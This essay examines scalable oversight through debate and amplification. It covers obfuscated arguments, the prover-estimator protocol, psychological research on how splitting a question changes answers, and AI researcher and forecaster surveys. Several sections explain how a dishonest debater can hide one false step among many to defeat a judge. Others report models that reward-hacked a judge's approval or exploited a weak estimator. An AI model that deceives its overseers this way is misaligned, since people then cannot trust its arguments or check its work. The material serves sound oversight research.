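4. Every round doubles the number of steps, but exactly one of them is still false. After four rounds there are 16 steps, each with a 94% chance of being right. After five rounds there are 32, each with a 97% chance.

In an ordinary argument, he looks for subclaims that are probably true if his answer is right and have about even odds of being true if it is wrong.

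For a round number, suppose that he ends up with 20 steps. Compare this tree with an honest one of the same shape, whose opponent lies about having doubts:

| | Obfuscated tree | Honest tree |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | false | true |
| Wrong steps | 1 of 20 | none |
| What the builder says about a step | it is right | it is right |
| What the opponent says about a step | 5% chance that it is wrong | 5% chance that it is wrong |
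| Chance that a randomly chosen step is right | 95% | 100% |

The weakest-link rule accepts both trees at any threshold below 95%. Multiplying the opponent's probabilities as if the steps were independent gives 0.95^20, or about 36%, for both. The correct figures are 0% for the first tree and 100% for the second. The honest debater in the first tree knows the main claim is false, but she can't use that knowledge to object to any particular step.

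Checking steps raises the judge's confidence very slowly. Suppose a tree has 20 steps, and she starts at even odds between its being honest and its having one wrong step, which she would recognise if she saw it. After she checks one step and finds it correct, the odds that the tree is honest are 20 to 19, or 51%. After ten correct steps they are 2 to 1. She has to check 18 steps before she is more than 90% confident. For a bigger tree with at most one wrong step, she would still have to check about 89% of the steps, but a debate lets her check only one step.

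The difficulty also hurts honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for the honest side of two physics puzzles. With less than half of each tree expanded, they had around 30 nodes, and the biggest disagreement at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. They write that the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident for the honest debater to win. Suppose that the honest debater says a step is 99.9% likely to be right, the dishonest one says 96%, and each is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. The honest debater scores ln(0.999/0.96), about 0.04, more than her opponent if the step is right, and ln(0.04/0.001), about 3.7, less if it is wrong. Her expected score is therefore higher only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure of the step. Ought's film-review judges disagreed by far more than the few percentage points that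 matter here.

In some cases, the honest debater could point out that her opponent's tree looks suspicious. For example, Barnes and Christiano imagine someone arguing that RSA-2048, a huge number used in cryptography, has no prime factors below some size X and none above it. At least one half of the argument is wrong, but nobody knows which. They doubt that this would fool a judge, who can see that searching for factors is much harder than checking a proof that the number isn't prime. But they thought they could build trees without such a giveaway for all the physics questions they had been studying. An expert who has done many physics problems may sense that an approach is making things messy, but that sense is hard to defend in a debate.

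The experiments show that people can make such arguments, but not how often they would succeed. The team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano nonetheless thought the problem might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate. In the discussion under their post, the reply to a question about amplification is that a tree can include subquestions the model can't answer, and that people may have to unpack the entire tree to tell such a split from a good one. An amplification tree can therefore go wrong in this way even if everyone in it is honest, because someone may choose the wrong split.

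### Asking the opponent for probabilities

One option is to make the debater write out the whole argument, so that the opponent can search all of it for the mistake. This loses the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to read a huge argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursive tree but does not require the opponent to find the mistake.

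The *prover* answers the question and splits the answer into subclaims. The *estimator* assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim in turn, and he assigns probabilities to the new parts. The score depends on the gap between his earlier probability for the subclaim and the one his new probabilities imply. If the gap is in the direction she named, she gains and he loses by the size of the gap. If it is in the opposite direction, he gains and she loses by that amount. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

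In the 20-step example, the estimator can say 95% for every step. Suppose the prover built the obfuscated tree, picks a step at random, and says the estimate is too low. Ignoring the protocol's weights on each round, she gains 0.05 on each of the 19 right steps and loses 0.95 on the wrong one, so her average gain is (19 × 0.05 − 0.95)/20 = 0. A prover with the honest tree gains 0.05 every time. The average gain over many debates can therefore be used to tell the two trees apart, which wasn't possible from a single debate.

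But 0.05 is a small error, and a dishonest estimator can exploit that. He can deny a true main claim and stay consistent by saying that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.05 on any step.

### The stability condition

For this reason, an honest prover needs an argument in which such small errors can't add up to a big one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this exactly. Take the correct answers to all the subclaims, and then replace them with random answers, each of which differs from the correct one with probability at most ε. The random answers may depend on each other in any way. The split is *ρ-stable* at that claim if, for every ε,

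P(the answer to the claim changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

The smaller ρ is, the less a small error on the subclaims can affect the main answer. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes flaws in one sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If errors hit a random quarter of the favourable studies, each of those has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ = 4. With a 5% chance of error per study, the chance of a wrong conclusion is therefore at most 4 × 5% = 20%. In a chain of 20 steps that all have to hold, a 5% chance of error per step can be enough to make a wrong conclusion certain, so ρ = 20.

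Stability is a matter of degree. Any split into q subclaims is q-stable, because the answer can't change unless at least one subanswer is wrong. The protocol improves on picking branches at random only if ρ is smaller than q. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With three levels and 20 subclaims per split, that is 8,000 debates at ρ = 20 but 64 at ρ = 4, ignoring constant factors.

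### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that her splits are ρ-stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if she is honest, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator with only somewhat more computing power than the prover can limit her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If training reaches the equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as he can, she therefore answers nearly all questions correctly.

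The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, so if the only available splits are unstable, the protocol rejects true arguments but doesn't start accepting false ones. Both systems may then have the correct answer without being able to get it accepted.

The theorem doesn't establish which real questions have stable arguments. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which for 20 subclaims is about 10^18, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the number of subclaims per split to a small constant. They prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers.

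The current version of the paper, dated July 23, 2026, corrects an error in the original. The original defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors found the error and fixed it by bounding the chance of a mistake on each subclaim by itself. The announcement of the original, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence, but the corrected paper doesn't contain that result.

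The theorem takes the correct answer as fixed before the debate starts, so stability only protects that answer against errors within one split. The taxi driver's two splits could both be stable, each with so many considerations on one side that a few mistakes wouldn't matter, and still lead to different answers about surgery because haloes count for more in one than in the other.

### Criticism and tests since 2025

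Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't believe the protocol solved the examples from her 2020 post. She read the original definition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

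Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people systematically judge negatively worded claims as less likely. The prover writes the subclaims, so she could choose wording that forces the estimator to contradict either himself or the human. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. Such a bias can make the full tree of human judgments unsafe even before anyone uses debate to shorten it. The theorem assumes that the human judgments at the bottom are correct, so it does not protect against bias in how people read a question.

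Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in both roles on questions about long texts, with larger models in place of the human judge. They report that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. The result suggests that training may not find the equilibrium even if one exists, but it is only a weak test of the theorem. The models started from a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, and in the untrained baseline the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas an obfuscated argument depends on subclaims that nobody can check.

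Other forms of debate have done better with model judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues its case, but only when the judge was able enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained directly on a judge's approval of their mathematics eventually became less accurate while the approval kept rising, and debate reduced this problem.

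Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation, and that he hoped to see more experiments with human participants. Barnes wanted those studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would ask whether the judges reached the correct answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

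## Psychological experiments on splitting a question

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether splitting a question differently changes people's answers. They write two versions of a question that should have the same answer and give each version to a randomly assigned group. Ought and the OpenAI debate team never gave judges the same claim under two different splits.

### A car that won't start

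Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied one for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main figures. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. One group saw six branches plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers told every group that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

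Someone who notices that the ignition system is missing from the tree should put ignition failures under "all other problems". The last row shows what that category should have received, based on the group that saw the full tree.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
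| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other" should have been* | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 percentage points, but the share assigned to "all other problems" rose by only about 6 points. Most of the rest went to the battery and the fuel system. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

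Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other" 21.5%, whereas other mechanics' answers to the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh because the mechanics assigned about 41% of the missing probability to "all other", compared with 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, though. A later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

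The error has several possible explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't on the page. They may also categorize causes differently from the full tree, for example by putting a loose wire under "battery" instead of "ignition". Or they may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations and identified the failure to think of unlisted causes as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, which ambiguous categories sometimes make worse.

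Splitting a branch can also change the answer. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they showed it as two separate branches, even though neither version of the tree left anything out.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person brings to mind. If A and B are the only possibilities, the judged probability of A is

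P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, that can't both happen. The theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

so listing the parts can raise the total support for A, but can't lower it.

For example, let A be "surgery leaves her with a lasting eye problem" and B "it doesn't". With invented values s(A) = 1 and s(B) = 9, the judged probability of a lasting problem is 1/10, or 10%. Suppose the question instead mentions "haloes at night, dry eyes or some other lasting problem", and these have support 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The total support for A is then 2, and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the question uses the original wording for A but spells out the good outcomes, raising s(B) to 14, the probability falls to 1/15, or about 7%. A patient who would accept a risk of up to 15% would choose surgery under the first and third descriptions but decline it under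 the second.

The formula also implies that two opposite answers always add up to 100%, since P(A,B) + P(B,A) = 1. With more than two possibilities, the total can be higher. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, each with support 1 when someone asks about it by name. If "any of the other three" has support 2 instead of 3, each outcome gets 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the four answers add up to 133%.

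### Doctors judging one outcome each

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving that stay but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

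This design is unusually close to amplification because a different person answers each piece. Lost context, which was a problem in Ought's film reviews, can't explain the result, since every physician read the same description of the patient and knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. A tree that passed these four numbers upward unchanged would give the person at the top probabilities that can't all be correct.

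She could divide each number by 1.64 to make them add up to 100%. But the results wouldn't necessarily match what the physicians would have said if they had considered all four outcomes together, and dividing wouldn't help if the tree had included a question about only one of them.

In another of their experiments, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but on the long list it and the three added diagnoses got 69% in total. Naming those diagnoses, which any doctor already knows about, lowered the probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

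The list also affected what people would do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. The share who recommended a brain scan was 20% when the text named only sinusitis as an example, and 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

However, 149 students who judged the heart-attack patient's chances of surviving or dying in hospital gave average answers of 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So there was little sign of the bias against negative wording that Charlie Steiner worried about in debate. Support theory predicts this result, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs of opposite answers that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less.

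Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that listing unusual examples of an event can lower its judged probability instead of raising it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. A tree that lists more possibilities may remind a worker of ones she had forgotten, or it may focus her attention on the wrong examples.

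### One death rate, four questions

Even a question with no list can have several reasonable forms. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups how deadly various conditions are. The first group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition die. The second heard how many people had the condition and estimated how many died. The third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and the fourth heard how many died and estimated how many survived. Fischhoff and MacGregor converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people with the condition.

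| | Death rate | Number who died | Survivors per death | Number who survived | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

The highest answer for heart attacks is about 210 times the lowest. Asking for the death rate directly gave the closest answers for heart attacks and diabetes, but the second question did best for influenza, so no single form was always best. These differences are much larger than the effects of listing diagnoses. Some of the difference may come from unfamiliar arithmetic, which a worker with a calculator and time to check would handle better.

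### A pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offered another explanation for why lists matter. They argued that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then don't adjust far enough. With two categories each starts at 50%, and with five each starts at 20%. We can write this as

judged probability = (1 − λ) × what the evidence suggests + λ × equal share

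where λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull.

The wording of a question can suggest categories without listing them. People may think of two possibilities, yes and no, when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but of seven days when asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that such changes in wording changed people's answers, but some of their groups had only about 20 people. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans. The last column below is calculated from their averages, assuming the formula holds exactly.

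| Question | Equal share under each wording | Average answer | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 0.15 |
| A sports result | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 0.08 |
| One of 30 shares does best | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 0.04 |
| A weather event covering five of seven days | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 0.47 |
| A candidate gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 0.31 |

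Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication. The sports result passed only one of their two main statistical tests, and the business result passed neither. Peer Community In, which ran the peer review, noted that most of the effects were in the same direction as in the original study but smaller.

The choice experiment failed to replicate. In 2003, 23% of people took a risky option under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. In the new study, the figures were 21% and 24%. The two tests weren't identical, because the original participants had a chance of receiving what they chose, while the new ones got a fixed payment. Still, a shift in a stated probability may not always carry through to a decision.

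The implied λ ranges from 0.04 to 0.47, so no single correction would fit all five questions. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model to explore a way around this. Suppose someone answers two separate yes-or-no questions, whether a cost will be under $10,000 and whether it will be under $20,000. If the pull toward 50% is equally strong in both, subtracting one answer from the other removes the 50% term. The difference is still too small by a factor of 1 − λ, but the ratio of two such differences doesn't depend on λ. This only works if the pull is constant across the questions, and someone has to see the answers together to do the subtraction.

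The effect persists when people trade for money in a competitive market. Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer had 192 people trade bets on future financial, sports and weather figures, in an experiment that The Journalist's Resource summarises. They divided the possible values into four ranges and, for each trading group, merged a different pair into one bet. Two separate bets sold for more in total than a merged bet covering the same values. The gap averaged 0.27 for finance, 0.23 for sports and 0.15 for weather. Each group saw only its own set of bets, so no trader could profit by buying the merged bet and selling the separate ones. If everyone who checks a judgment sees the same split, their checking may therefore not remove its effect.

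### Giving more weight to what the tree divides

In amplification, the splits that matter most may be those that divide up what a person cares about. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied such splits in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. They asked people to weight the considerations in a decision, and varied how finely each one was divided. People gave a consideration more weight when it was divided more finely, although the consideration itself was the same.

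A numerical example shows how this could decide the surgery question. Suppose that the patient would give savings a weight of 0.55 and eye problems 0.45 if the form of the question had no effect on her. Surgery wins on savings and glasses win on eye problems, by equal margins. Now apply the equal-share formula to her weights, with λ = 0.4:

| What the tree lists | Weight on savings | Weight on eye problems | Choice |
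|---|---|---|---|
| Savings; eye problems | 0.53 | 0.47 | surgery |
| Savings; haloes; dry eyes; infection | 0.43 | 0.57 | glasses |
| Money saved; time saved; eye problems | 0.60 | 0.40 | surgery |

In the middle row, savings get 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.43. The tree contains no false statements and omits nothing the patient cares about, but its author had more to say about eyes than about money.

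Strong preferences may reduce this effect. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people spread money among beneficiaries, and their choices among things to consume, partly according to how the options were grouped. The effect was weaker in people who had more experience of telling the options apart, or whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. So the taxi driver might put night vision first however the options were grouped. Someone who has never thought about haloes would be easier to sway, and she also most needs help with the question.

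Ding and Feldman report that Reichelson and colleagues failed in 2017 to reproduce the 2005 paper's finding about choosing sweets from bowls, but that Li and Feldman successfully replicated work from the paper in 2024. Ding and Feldman also describe a study by Feng and colleagues in which grouping job applicants by gender, nationality or university led people, including experienced recruiters, to choose a set of applicants that was more varied on that criterion.

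### Two sensible choices, one bad combination

Splitting can also produce a bad result when each answer is reasonable and the question has no misleading wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to make a pair of decisions after looking at both:

- They could take a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B).
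- They could take a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D).

Most people preferred the sure gain but gambled to avoid the sure loss, and 73% chose A and D together. Only 3% chose B and C. Adding up the amounts shows what each pair gives:

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The combination of B and C is better by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the totals for each combination to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

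Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that almost anyone who decides one gamble at a time will, for some pair of simple, independent choices, pick a combination that is worse than another available one. The exception is a person whose attitude to a gamble never depends on how much money she already has. Many people also chose worse combinations like this in a laboratory experiment with real money and in a large survey of Americans.

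For a tree of workers, then, a better answer to each piece isn't always enough. One worker could choose A and another D, each following the patient's preferences perfectly, and the mistake would appear only when someone added up the amounts. A person higher in the tree can add them up if the workers report "gain $240 for sure", but not if they report only "choose A".

### When splitting helps

Splitting a factual question often improves the answer. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to estimate either whole quantities directly or the parts of each quantity. Those who estimated the parts were more accurate, especially on problems that people knew little about.

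In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong ran experiments in which 280 people estimated quantities that can be found by multiplying several parts. Splitting the question helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise, it often made their estimates worse.

Suppose someone wants to estimate how many laser eye operations take place in a country each year. She can multiply the population by the share of people who need glasses and the share of those who have surgery in a given year. If each of these three numbers is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√3, or 3.3. This is much better than a direct guess that might be wrong by a factor of 20, but worse than one that is usually within a factor of 2. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is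 wrong by a factor of 8.

In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), MacGregor recommends splitting a question when people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. He also recommends using several different splits and several people. Agreement between splits gives some reassurance about an estimate, but splits that rely on the same bad figure can agree and still be wrong.

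### What carries over to amplification

Most people in these experiments could read the whole question, which should have made them less sensitive to how it was split than workers in amplification. The students with the pruned fault tree knew they were judging why a car wouldn't start, and Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see both gambles. A worker who sees only one branch has less chance to notice what the other branches leave out.

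However, these people got little time, training or help. In amplification, someone could ask a fresh worker which causes the fault tree omitted before anyone assigned percentages. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors divide up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. A worker's decomposition policy could include this advice, but workers would still have to judge what counts as similar detail, and they might judge it differently in the taxi driver's two trees.

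Practice would probably help too, although the mechanics' results suggest that knowing the subject isn't enough. Training in judgment may do more than experience with cars. Slovic and colleagues describe an attempt to reduce overconfidence, which is a different problem, through a 20-minute lecture and some further instructions. People's judgments improved only somewhat, and 17% of the answers to which they then gave odds of at least 50 to 1 were wrong. However, a short lecture is only weak evidence of what months of practice at splitting questions could do.

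The most useful check might be to split the question in two different ways. If someone had asked a second group of physicians to divide 100% among all four outcomes for the heart-attack patient, the gap between their answers and the separate estimates would have been obvious. Hospital records could then show which method was more accurate for survival. If two trees give haloes different weights, the person at the top can notice the difference and reconsider, but her new answer may depend on how someone presents the difference to her.

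## Expert surveys and forecasts that asked the same thing in two ways

The mechanics who judged a fault tree did better than students but still put too little under "all other problems". AI researchers and professional forecasters have since answered much harder questions about the future of AI, and their answers also changed with the form of the question. Most of these forecasts concern dates decades away, so no one can yet tell which form gave the better answer.

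### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One aim was to learn when they expect machines to outperform people at everything, and the surveys asked this in two ways. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording from 2023, when 2,778 people took part:

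- *High-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- *Full automation of labor* exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions told respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

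The survey assigned question variants to respondents at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50%.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
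|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the last survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. The figures for it come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The gap has shrunk since 2022 but is still decades long.

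Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 responded, and about 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. These are reasons to doubt that either 2042 or 2098 represents the opinion of the whole field. They don't explain the gap between the two dates, because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions.

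### Whether the two questions match

If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four surveys it was at least 56 years later.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, cites the 2023 gap as a framing effect. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical person. Under that definition, respondents could reasonably expect high-level machine intelligence long before full automation. The survey asked about every task, so the gap needs another explanation.

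Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They might also have answered about adoption despite being told not to. And someone could reject the idea that the two questions are equivalent, since doing a job for years may take more than being able to do each of its tasks when asked.

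When respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical", followed by scientific jobs (77). If respondents had put full automation so late mainly because they were picturing physical jobs, such as plumber and electrician, those jobs should have come up more often, though this is only weak evidence.

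For amplification, the most important difference is in the questions that came before the main one. The people asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named a job that would be among the last to go and gave a date for that too. These earlier questions in effect split the main question into parts. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace mathematicians until 2150 would contradict themselves by saying that machines will replace all workers by 2047.

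This could be an improvement, because a careful person would look for the hardest case when judging a claim about *all* occupations. But one difficult example could also have taken up too much of people's attention. The surveys can't separate the effect of the word "occupations" from the effect of the earlier questions. To separate them, AI Impacts would have to ask some people about all occupations without the list of jobs, and others about all tasks after having them estimate a date for the hardest task they can think of.

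### Changes that leave the event alone

Varying the form of the answer gives a cleaner test. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs would put all six points on the same curve. But the respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

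In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues again found no explanation for the gap between tasks and occupations. They report that asking for probabilities produced later dates in 2016 and 2022 as well. They don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Part of the difference between the two forms may come from fitting curves to only three points. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

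In 2023 the researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They asked one group about "future AI advances" causing this, and another about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The second is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. But the average answer was 16.2% in the first group and 19.4% in the second, with medians of 5% and 10%. The difference in averages is about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. The 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Support theory predicts this kind of error, since naming a cause can bring to mind evidence that the general description doesn't.

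Other changes had very little effect. Adding work on bias and fairness to a list of examples of AI safety research did not change people's views on how much society should prioritize such research. At the other extreme, Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and numerical training might make AI researchers less susceptible to some of these effects.

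### Six premises and one conclusion

Unlike these respondents, Joe Carlsmith built a tree of conditional probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He split the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

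Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to judge the same premises. They worked alone at first, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
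|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
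| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| *All six multiplied* | *5.1%* | *0.2%* |

The superforecasters also judged the whole claim, and their median was 1%. That is about five times the product of their medians.

For a coherent judge the two figures would be equal, because multiplying probabilities that each assume the earlier premises is another exact rule, like the one that gave 84% for both splits of the surgery question. But that applies to one person's numbers. Multiplying the medians of a group can give something quite different from the median of its members' products, even if everyone in it is coherent. With three invented forecasters and two premises:

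| | First premise | Second, if the first is true | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Carla | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| *Median* | *5%* | *5%* | *4%* |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25%, a sixteenth of the median answer for both. So the gap between 0.2% and 1% doesn't show that any superforecaster contradicted herself. Testing that would require comparing each forecaster's overall estimate with the product of her component estimates.

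Good Judgment also asked two related questions. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a chance of about 2.4% that both happen. This differs from the other two estimates because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. The 40% is also hard to reconcile with the 80% they gave Carlsmith's first premise. He points out that both could be right because the definitions differ, but he isn't sure they differ enough. One forecaster gave two answers to a question because "strategic awareness", part of Carlsmith's description of the systems, could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them.

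### Does a long chain push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one misuse of such chains the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists many events that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number. As with extra steps under the weakest-link rule, each new premise can only make the conclusion harder to accept. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters it surveyed whether the products of their probabilities differed from their direct estimates, and named three possible causes of the problem.

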